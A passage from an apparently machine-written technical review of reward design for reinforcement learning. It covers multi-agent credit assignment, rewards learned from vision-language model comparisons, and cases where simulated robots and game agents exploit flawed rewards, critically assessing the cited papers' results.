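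Wang and colleagues support the result with a proof that noisy feedback does little damage on average. The proof assumes that people's errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover someone who consistently misunderstands the task. It also compares the team with its own performance before the feedback, not with what it would have achieved by training normally.

Replacing the person with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, brought little benefit. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one video frame per second. In their example, the person pointed out that the cooks had the wrong vegetables and needed to chop and mix them before serving. Gemini recommended better coordination, which no template can express. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now very old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

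The method also worked in simulated five-a-side football. A person typically watched the first minute of play and gave advice, such as to run into space. The resulting team won more often than teams trained with the standard methods.

### Training with the whole kitchen in view

The usual reply to the hidden-teammate problem is that the reward code can use positions the cook can't observe. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the training system uses the positions of all the agents, while each trained agent acts only on its own observations. The simulator tracks the teammate's position, so the reward code can return −1 when the teammate is approaching the onion and 0 otherwise.

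The cook still can't see its teammate, so if its observations don't distinguish the two cases, it has to make one choice for both. But the average reward behind that choice now comes from fresh rollouts, so when the teammate's rate rises from 30% to 80%, the average penalty moves from −0.3 to −0.8 without anyone editing the program. Correct rewards also let a cook with memory discover clues, such as having just seen its teammate walk toward the onion. With a purely local program, someone would have to think of those clues and write them into the code.

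This is a good answer for training in simulation, and it is separate from the choice of critic. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of PPO for teams. In independent PPO, each cook learns from its own observations, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds a critic that reads all the cooks' observations. MAPPO often did no better than independent PPO. A critic that reads every cook's observations can help agents learn from a given reward, but it can't correct a reward program that reads the wrong variables.

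Centralised training fails if the full state is unavailable. Robots that learn in a real warehouse need overhead cameras or another tracking system to provide it, and robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory need such a system wherever they go. Without one, the reward program has to use the robots' own sensors, and the averaging problem returns.

It also fails if the deployed agent has to distinguish cases it can't observe. Suppose two robots share an area where a collision would badly damage both, and each detects the other too late to stop. With accurate penalties in training, they will learn either to avoid the area or to accept the risk. To use the area safely, they need better sensors or a way to communicate.

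A subtler failure occurs when the teammate changes after training. A cook may train with a partner that goes for the onion 30% of the time, then work with a person who does so 80% of the time. Even though every reward during training was correct, the policy learned what works on average with the first partner, not with the person.

"Approaching the onion" describes an intention as well as a position. A simulator can expose a simulated teammate's current command, such as Get-Onion, but there is no such variable for a human teammate. The program has to infer the intention from the person's movements, and someone walking towards the onion may be going to get the plate behind it.

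### Giving agents more to observe

LERO, by Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, follows the centralised approach for rewards but also changes what the agents observe. OpenAI's o3-mini writes two kinds of function, and a search over four rounds keeps the best and asks for improved versions. The reward for agent i mixes its own contribution with the team's result:

Rᵢ = αᵢ · R_local + (1 − αᵢ) · R_global.

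The other function computes extra numbers for the agents to observe, so LERO resembles the LIMEN system but for teams.

The tests use two tasks with agents moving on a plane. In "simple spread", three agents have to cover three landmarks, and two agents at the same landmark count only once. In "simple reference", two agents each have a landmark to reach, but each receives only its partner's target and has to communicate it. The reward code can read every agent's position and speed. One program for simple reference gives an agent more reward as its partner nears the right landmark, and gives the team a bonus of 20 when both arrive.

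Wei and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO and with two algorithms, VDN and QMIX, that build an estimate of the team's future reward from a separate estimate for each agent. These are the shares of landmarks covered after the full search:

| Task and algorithm | Original | New rewards only | New observations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, MAPPO | 24.0% | 32.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Spread, VDN | 38.0% | 36.6% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
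| Spread, QMIX | 24.0% | 34.6% | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| Reference, MAPPO | 23.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Reference, VDN | 23.0% | 38.0% | – | 83.0% |
| Reference, QMIX | 29.0% | 31.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that new observations and new rewards together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Only one complete row supports this, simple spread with QMIX. In the other four complete rows, adding new rewards to new observations left the result identical to the first decimal place, which suggests that both columns report the same training runs. The table also gives no measure of variation between runs. With MAPPO on simple spread, though, new observations helped so much more than new rewards that the original observations were probably the main obstacle, as they were in LIMEN's grid worlds.

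The prompt specifies a function that computes the extra numbers from all the agents' observations. In the best function for simple reference, five of the nine outputs depend on the partner's observations, so the agents would have to send each other their observations at every step, even after training. This is reasonable for robots with a reliable radio link. However, the paper's formula takes only an agent's own observation and history, and Wei and colleagues describe the result as inferred context, although the agents are communicating the missing information rather than inferring it.

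The generated function also makes the simple reference task easier. An agent's own target appears only in its partner's observation, as a colour, and the point of the task is for the partner to convey it in a message. The function uses that colour to calculate three of the numbers it passes on, so some of the information reaches the agent without a message. The 83% therefore can't be fairly compared with the original 23%.

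For the two cooks, a message with the teammate's position and destination would solve the problem completely, because both the reward code and the cook could then tell the two cases apart.

### Rewards from what each robot senses

Some tasks don't require knowing distant positions. In *LAMARL*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 30 simulated robots spread out evenly inside target shapes such as letters. Each robot senses only what is within 0.4 metres. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a reward that returns 1 if the robot is inside the shape, isn't colliding with a neighbour, and has no unoccupied part of the shape left to explore nearby, and 0 otherwise.

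This works because the conditions concern only nearby things. Two robots collide when their centres are less than 0.2 metres apart, which is well within sensing range, so no collision can happen out of view. In the kitchen, the teammate matters at a distance of three squares, but the cook can see only two squares away.

Each robot's observation has places for the relative positions of six neighbours, and if fewer are in range, the system fills the rest with zeros. A relative position of zero means that a neighbour is in exactly the same spot as the robot, so a program that calculated distances from the padded list would register collisions with robots that don't exist. To avoid this, the program has to skip the empty places or use a separate list of real neighbours.

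A local reward can't measure how evenly the group has spread out, because no robot sees the whole group. Zhu and colleagues found that their method was less effective on shapes such as L and T. They attribute this to the simple reward, which works poorly in narrow passages and corners.

The reward also had help. The language model wrote a second function, a rough hand-coded policy that pulls robots into the shape, pushes neighbours apart and matches their speeds. Training penalises a robot for straying from this policy, by maximising

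Q − α(a − a_prior)²,

where Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, a is the robot's action and a_prior is the rough policy's action. Training with the rough policy was on average 1.86 times as fast, which the paper describes as an improvement of 185.9%.

The final policies matched a carefully hand-designed controller, covering 58% of the shape's area on average. Robots trained with a handwritten reward covered 56%, but they trained without the rough policy, so this comparison doesn't show that the generated reward was better. Robots were also scored on spacing, where lower scores mean more even spacing. For the letter R, without the rough policy, robots trained with the generated reward scored 0.15 and those trained with the handwritten one scored 0.13. Adding the rough policy improved the score for the generated reward to 0.11, so the rough policy probably explains the advantage, at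 least for that letter. Eight real robots later formed several letters using policies trained in the same way.

People had to prepare a lot for the model to write these functions. With the full prompt, 68.5% of 200 attempts produced functions with the intended logic. Without the ready-made helper functions, the rate fell to 2.5%. These helpers extract facts about the local scene, much as `check_grasp` does for the stacking arm.

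Zhu and colleagues also replaced the centralised critic with one that reads a single robot's observation and action. This was necessary for large groups because the centralised critic's input grows with each added robot. Centralised training can thus be impractical even in a simulator that stores every robot's position.

Formation control is an intermediate case, because the robots need one another's positions but can get them by radio. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wanted a group of robots to keep its shape while moving around obstacles. Earlier systems gave the language model a description of the whole environment, whereas theirs describes what each robot can observe: its destination, speed and heading, the positions and speeds of nearby obstacles, and the coordinates its neighbours send.

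Raw coordinates are awkward for a reward, since a formation is still correct after it turns or grows. The system therefore converts them into one number. It gives every pair of connected robots a weight equal to the square of the distance between them, and arranges the weights in a matrix L̂, rescaled so that only their proportions matter. The formation error is

f = ‖L̂ − L̂_desired‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the actual and desired matrices. If every distance doubles, every weight becomes four times as large, the rescaling cancels the change, and f stays the same. The language model can then simply penalise f. People have done the difficult part by deciding what counts as the same formation. The number is also only as good as the messages behind it, because a robot that falls silent leaves a gap in the matrix.

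### Who gets the credit

A program that can read every position must still specify which agent to reward. Urgun and Gungor show how much this choice matters in a kitchen where a counter separates two chefs. The supplier can reach the onions and has to pass them across to the cook, who can reach the pot. Only a three-onion soup earns the delivery reward of 20.

The simulator's built-in shaping gives a reward of 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Only the chef who performs the action receives the reward, so the supplier gets nothing for passing onions, although no soup can be made without them. Splitting the same bonuses equally between the chefs raised the average return from 0.4 to 65.6.

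The bonuses have another fault. Chefs receive the bonus of 5 for picking up a soup even if the soup is worthless. Chefs trained with the built-in shaping delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None of the soups was valid, and 386 contained a single onion.

A training summary like Eureka's would show high bonuses and a low return but not why. Urgun and Gungor therefore built a diagnostic module that tests the reward program directly. It replays a recorded moment from a game twice, once with the chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compares the rewards. The built-in shaping gives 5 more for picking up a worthless soup than for standing still, so the module flags it. In the foraging task, the module checks what each agent earns when the pair makes progress. It showed that the handwritten reward gave an agent 0.056 on average for approaching its own nearest food in a way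 that moved the pair further from any food they could reach together.

A language model agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, reads these measurements and rewrites the program. In the divided kitchen, its repair went through several versions:

| Version | Extra reward for picking up a worthless soup | Return in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for invalid soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
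| Smaller penalties, shared credit for adding ingredients | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Pickup reward corrected | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Supplier also rewarded when the cook collects a valid soup | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalising bad soups stopped the chef agents from making them but didn't teach them to make good ones. Performance jumped when the supplier agent began to receive a share of the credit, although that version of the reward also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early.

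To isolate the effect of credit, Urgun and Gungor took the final program and changed only how the reward for adding an ingredient was split. The cook had received 4.5 and the supplier 1.5, and in the altered version the cook got all 6. The team's total was the same, but the average return fell by 67.7 points to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 per episode to 2.1. This is the strongest evidence in the study. The return dropped with all five training seeds, and the researchers had decided on the change before seeing any final results.

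The case for the diagnostic module is weaker. The researchers compared it with a Eureka-style search and with the same agent without the module. They also used a second cooking task, in which the chefs work in separate kitchens, each with its own ingredients and serving counter, and share two pots. These are the average returns:

| Reward | Divided kitchen | Separate kitchens | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
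| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Handwritten, shared credit | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Agent without the module | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Agent with the module | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The agent with the module came first on every task, but its lead in the separate kitchens was small compared with the variation between training runs. In the divided kitchen, its lead over the Eureka-style search shrank from 22 points to 5 when training lasted twice as long. The researchers ran each search only once, so the ranking could change if the searches were repeated.

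The module also contains much human knowledge, since its designers decided in advance which events count as useful and which as mistakes, and wrote separate tests for cooking and foraging. In the separate kitchens, the agent without the module found the problem of invalid soups by itself. The module seems most useful for faults that are hard to spot in the code or the training statistics, such as the supplier's missing credit.

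How the code divides credit matters only if the training algorithm keeps the agents' rewards separate. Urgun and Gungor made their algorithm do this, but many algorithms for cooperative teams add the rewards into one team reward. Rewards of 4.5 and 1.5 are then treated the same as 6 and 0, because both add up to 6, and the algorithm has to work out each agent's contribution itself. Some methods instead learn how to divide the reward from rankings of what the agents did.

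## Rewards that do not need detailed state

A reward program for folding a crumpled towel would have to track many points on the cloth, because a few variables can't describe its shape, and the points that matter change from one fold to the next. But a person can look at two photos and pick the better fold. Some methods learn a reward from judgements like this, so the environment doesn't have to expose any positions. Others keep the reward code but change its inputs or the feedback that shapes it.

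### Turning comparisons into numbers

A comparison shows only which of two observations is better, while reinforcement learning needs a number at every step. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It gives each observation o a score r(o), and the probability that a judge prefers o₁ to o₂ is

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))).

This is the formula that Lang and colleagues used for human evaluators, applied here to single observations instead of whole runs.

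Suppose a neural network scores a photo of a half-folded towel at 1 and a photo of a crumpled one at 0. The formula gives 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73, which is the predicted probability that a judge will prefer the half-folded towel. If the judge does, the training loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the judge prefers the crumpled towel, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient almost three times as large. After enough comparisons, the network can score photos that nobody has compared, and its score is used as the reward.

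Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change what the robot learns. If the episode ends as soon as the towel is folded, an extra 10 at every step rewards the robot for putting off the last fold. The designer therefore has to choose the overall level of the scores.

### Comparing images

In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model makes the comparisons. (This is a different Wang from the one behind M3HF.) While the robot trains, the system stores camera images and periodically sends random pairs to the model with a short description of the goal. The model first describes and compares the two images, then answers 0 if the first is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if it can't tell them apart. The system drops the −1 answers, trains the reward network on the rest,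 and recalculates the reward for everything the robot has done so far.

The researchers tested this method on seven simulated tasks, including folding cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. The method beat four other ways of getting a reward from images, such as asking the model for a score between 0 and 1. On six of the tasks, it did at least as well as it did when the comparisons came from the benchmark's own reward. The model's answers were more accurate when the two images differed more. The learned reward was noisy, though, and often dipped while an expert's run was still making progress.

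The reward did not need state, but the policies received state variables as their observations. For the three tasks with solid objects, the simulator also made the robot invisible in the images, so the arm could never block the view of the object. With a real camera, extra software would have to remove the arm from the images, and it could not recover an object that the arm had hidden.

Later work has mostly tried to get more out of each query. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to a fixed set of recorded images. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri and Kawada, 2026) has the model rank whole lists of images, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines comparisons with absolute rewards. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs that the model can tell apart, because models often give no answer. It reports an average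 success rate of 88.9%, which is 23.3 points above its baselines.

It is not clear whether ratings work better than comparisons. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), ERL-VLM, which learns from ratings of single observations, beat all its baselines, including RL-VLM-F, on six of seven tasks. On some of the tasks, however, RL-VLM-F had only about 75 comparisons. In *CoRe* (2026), Ni, Lu and Cai gave both methods about 5,000 labels on seven robot tasks, and RL-VLM-F did better, with an average success rate of 57% compared with 37% for ERL-VLM.

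### Reward code against model judgements

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared reward code directly with rewards learned from a model's judgements. It used four types of problem: operating web pages, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and three robot tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The first three provide text observations, and the robot tasks provide camera images. Learning from comparisons was the only method that worked on all four. The success of reward code depended heavily on whether the environment provided variables for it to read.

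On the robot tasks, the researchers also measured how much extra information the code needed:

| Reward | Model | Extra information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstrations | 79% |
| Code, from the robot's state readings | GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| Code, from the robot's state readings | GPT-4o | Background knowledge | 76% |
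| Code, from the robot's state readings | Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge | 10% |
| Comparisons of images | PaliGemma | None listed | 72% |

The three best results are too close to rank. GPT-4o's code did as well as the comparisons from PaliGemma, a much smaller open model, when it had the right information, but almost never worked without it. The code for state readings followed the approach of Language to Rewards rather than a Eureka-style search, so these results don't show how well reward code can do after many rounds of revision.

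The comparisons may also have relied on extra information, in the form of captions by GPT-4o. On one of the three tasks, sweeping a cube into a hole, PaliGemma's comparisons led to a success rate of only 15%. Performance improved a lot after the researchers trained PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images from the task. The 72% may include results after this training. If it is instead an average over the three tasks without the training, the policies must have succeeded on the other two almost every time.

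An experiment in NetHack shows that a judge may need more than one observation. To encourage exploration, the researchers had the model compare short sequences of play and told it to prefer those that avoided repetition. This worked about as well as an earlier method that counted how often the agent had seen each observation. But performance collapsed when the reward network read only the current observation, because a single screen doesn't show whether the agent has been repeating itself. It also collapsed when the researchers collected all the comparisons before training, probably because the agent soon reached situations that the comparisons did not cover.

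Ni and colleagues provide a newer comparison. Their system, CoRe, adds the reward from a program that reads state variables to the reward from a neural network that learns from a model's comparisons of videos. They also tested each part alone and ran the earlier methods themselves. The first column below is the average success rate on seven MetaWorld tasks with solid objects. In the other columns, higher scores are better.

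| Reward | Solid objects | Fold cloth | Straighten rope | Move water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's dense reward | 99% | −0.08 | 18.1 | −18.3 |
| Eureka | 76% | −0.19 | 16.2 | −38.8 |
| Text2Reward | 74% | −0.22 | 17.4 | −43.7 |
| RL-VLM-F | 57% | −0.12 | 17.9 | −36.4 |
| CoRe, code only | 83% | −0.32 | 18.6 | −35.8 |
| CoRe, images only | 59% | −0.14 | 19.0 | −33.2 |
| CoRe, both | 99% | −0.10 | 20.6 | −30.0 |

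On average, rewards written as code did better with solid objects, and rewards learned from images did better with cloth, rope and water. The pattern holds both for the earlier methods and for the two parts of CoRe, which makes it more believable. Results on individual tasks varied, though. RL-VLM-F succeeded 73% of the time at hammering a nail, against 33% for Eureka, but never succeeded at pressing a button. Each result comes from three training runs, and Eureka wrote four programs per round instead of its usual 16.

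The API cost per task averaged $0.03 for Eureka and $0.79 for RL-VLM-F, so neither is expensive. Ni and colleagues also report running times of 1.87 hours for Eureka and 6.72 for RL-VLM-F, but I would not rely on the Eureka figure, because one ordinary training run took 0.97 hours and five full rounds in a row would take nearly five.

CoRe also needed state information on real robots. When it moved its policies to a real arm, it tracked the poses of solid objects with visual markers stuck on them, and the corners of the cloth and points along the rope by colour.

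### What visual rewards miss

Since 2024, researchers have also trained general visual reward models, which score videos of many tasks without new labels for each one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators were good at picking the most complete attempt at a task from their final scores, but much worse at scoring the intermediate steps.

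Lost progress is hard to detect, for example when a robot knocks over a shelf it has just filled. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two moments at a time, detected 36% of such setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it received the whole video in order, 74% of its reports were correct, but it detected only 24% of the setbacks. Many evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A common test of visual rewards can't detect this because it checks whether scores rise during successful runs, so a score based on elapsed time alone gets a perfect result.

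None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the important part of the scene. When no view showed the task, most of those comparing pairs of images still reported progress. RL-VLM-F's −1 answer doesn't solve this, because it means that two images look equally good, not that the gripper is hiding the cube in both. Extra cameras helped models that had a separate input for each view.

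Training can make such mistakes more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) further trained a policy that sometimes opened the middle drawer, as instructed, and sometimes the upper one. The reward came from Robometer, a visual reward model that scored both outcomes highly. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the wrong-drawer rate rose by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's own check of the middle drawer, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

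Right and wrong openings can both become more common because they replace rollouts that achieve nothing. Suppose that 17% of rollouts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one, and 69% achieve nothing. If both kinds of opening score high, and training makes each three times as likely relative to the useless rollouts, the relative weights become 51, 42 and 69. The shares are then 31%, 26% and 43%. Someone who tracks only the success rate would see an improvement and miss the rise in wrong openings.

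Robometer looked accurate before training because most failures were easy to recognise. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The problem also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24%.

Luo and colleagues stopped Robometer from rewarding the policy for moving the wrong drawer by scoring each run on altered images, in which every object that the instruction didn't mention was back in its original place. The fix needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put the other objects back and render the scene again. It therefore relies on some of the detailed state that a visual reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

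### Ranking each agent's contribution

Comparisons can also divide credit within a team. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), Lin, Shi and colleagues have a language model rank the two states in each successive pair, once for each agent. In the prompt, they label that agent "ego" and the others "teammate", and ask whether the ego agent's action helps the team, assuming its teammates will act as well as possible. If one agent makes a good move while another makes a bad one, the model ranks the same two states in opposite orders for the two agents.

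A neural network σ learns to score states from these rankings. Agents with the same job can share a network, and others get their own. An agent's reward for moving from observation o to o′ is

r = σ(o′) − σ(o),

except that an agent that stands still gets 0. This looks like the potential-based reward from the bicycle example, without the discount factor, but the exception breaks the cancellation. Suppose that a teammate's move lowers an agent's score from 3 to 1 while the agent stands still, and the agent then raises it back to 3. It earns 2, although the score is back where it started, and in principle this could happen again and again.

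The method is designed to cope with inconsistent rankings. If the model ranks the same pair many times and prefers the later state in a share p of its answers, the training loss for that pair is lowest when

σ(o′) − σ(o) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The reward is 2.2 for p = 0.9, 1.1 for p = 0.75, and 0 for p = 0.5. When the model is uncertain, the agent receives little or no reward instead of a large one that may be wrong, but it also gets less guidance.

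Lin and colleagues tested this by flipping correct rankings at random. If each ranking has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of four independent rankings is wrong 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single ranking. Another 26% of pairs end in a tie and contribute nothing. In a task where two agents have to trigger two switches to open a door, training failed with one such ranking per pair but produced some useful policies with four.

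Asking a model for the same ranking again helps only if its mistakes vary. A model that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong ranking every time, in which case repeated queries do not weaken the wrong reward. In a game where five pistons push a ball, GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics, and agents learned slightly more slowly from its rankings than from those of two smaller Llama models.

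These rankings replace the reward formula but still need most of the same detailed state, because the language model reads a text description of the scene, not an image. In a rescue task, the prompt includes the agents' coordinates, the location of each piece of rubble, and which pieces block the only passage to a victim. Someone has to produce this description from the simulator's variables. A description of one cook's patch of the kitchen would leave out the hidden teammate, just as reward code would.

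### Keeping the code and changing what feeds it

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023; not the Li of ARBO) limits its Minecraft reward code to what a player could roughly know: the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, health, and where the agent has been. The code can also store information for later steps. The game still has to supply these values as numbers, but the code doesn't read anything out of view.

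The language model decides only whether each part of the reward is positive, negative or zero. The size is fixed:

R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 · sgn(dense),

where the sparse part covers success and serious failures such as death, and the dense part covers everything on the way. This prevents a small mistake in the weights from drowning out the goal, though many small rewards can still add up.

After training, a second language model reads the last part of each failed run and suggests why it failed. The first model then revises the code, and a third checks it. One search for diamonds went through three revisions:

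1. The agent walked back and forth to collect a reward for moving, so the new code rewarded only places it hadn't visited.
2. The agent died in lava, so the code penalised having lava in view.
3. The agent looked up or down so that it no longer saw the lava, which also stopped it from exploring. The code then limited how far it could tilt its view, and it learned to turn away from the lava and keep searching.

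The second revision shows a general danger of rewarding what an agent observes. The penalty was for seeing lava, so the agent could avoid the penalty by looking away instead of keeping its distance. A program that could read the agent's true distance from the lava would not have had this loophole. Li and colleagues report that their system, starting from the surface, obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts.

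**Video feedback.** The code half of CoRe still reads state variables, but a vision-language model helps choose the program. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of short videos, and the system keeps the program whose total rewards agree with the most comparisons. Like CARD's test on old rollouts, this check doesn't require training a new policy. It can also account for qualities that a success measure omits. In the hammering task, a program that heavily rewards driving in the nail can teach the robot to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. The vision-language model can rank a run that uses the head higher.

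Gemini was right on 51.5% of the video pairs, wrong on 15.0%, and gave no preference on the rest, so it was right in 77% of the cases where it chose. With pairs of single images, it was right in 73% of such cases. After four rounds of selection, the average success rate of the code alone on the seven solid-object tasks rose from 53% to 83%, though some of the increase may come from trying more programs. Gemini's task was easier here than in M3HF, where an older version had to write advice for the cooks.

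*Text2Touch* (Field et al., 2025) uses privileged state in the reward code but trains a robot that can work without it. Language models wrote rewards for turning an object in a four-fingered hand, using more than 70 variables from the simulator. The researchers first trained a policy that could also use privileged state, then trained a second policy to imitate it using only readings from touch sensors and the hand's joints. The second policy worked on a real hand and turned objects faster and more steadily than one trained with a carefully tuned human reward. Such imitation usually carries the risk that the robot never learns to gather information, but the risk is smaller here because a hand that is turning an object touches it constantly.

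### Costs and corrections

The methods differ in what they need and in how easily a person can repair them:

| Method | State the reward needs | Can a person read it? | Cost at each training step | Typical error | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward code | Every variable it scores | Yes | Almost none | Wrong sign or missing variable | Edit a line or comment on a video |
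| RL-VLM-F | None, but a clear view | No | A small network and a new image | Noisy scores | Add or relabel comparisons |
| General visual reward model | None, but a clear view | No | A large network, if it scores every step | Credit for the wrong object | Collect examples of the failure and retrain |
| Lin and colleagues' rankings | A text description of the whole team | Only the prompts and rankings | A small network | The same misunderstanding every time | Change the prompt and rank again |
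| Auto MC-Reward | Visible surroundings, inventory, health and location | Yes | Almost none | The agent changes its view | Edit a line |
| Code chosen from videos | Every variable it scores, plus video | Yes | Almost none | Agreement with mistaken labels | Edit the code or relabel videos |
| Text2Touch | Full simulator state, in training only | Yes | Almost none, but a second policy to train | Simulated touch that differs from real touch | Edit the code and retrain both policies |

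The wrong-drawer example shows how much the last column matters. If a program mistakenly measures how far the upper drawer has opened, a person can find the mistake in the code and change one name. A person can't find the corresponding mistake in Robometer by reading its weights. They would have to notice it in videos, collect enough examples of wrong drawers, retrain the model, and check that it still works on other tasks.

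Combining code with a learned reward gave Ni and colleagues their best results, but it makes the reward harder to inspect. CoRe limits each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 at every step, so the learned part, which nobody can read, can cancel the reward from the code.
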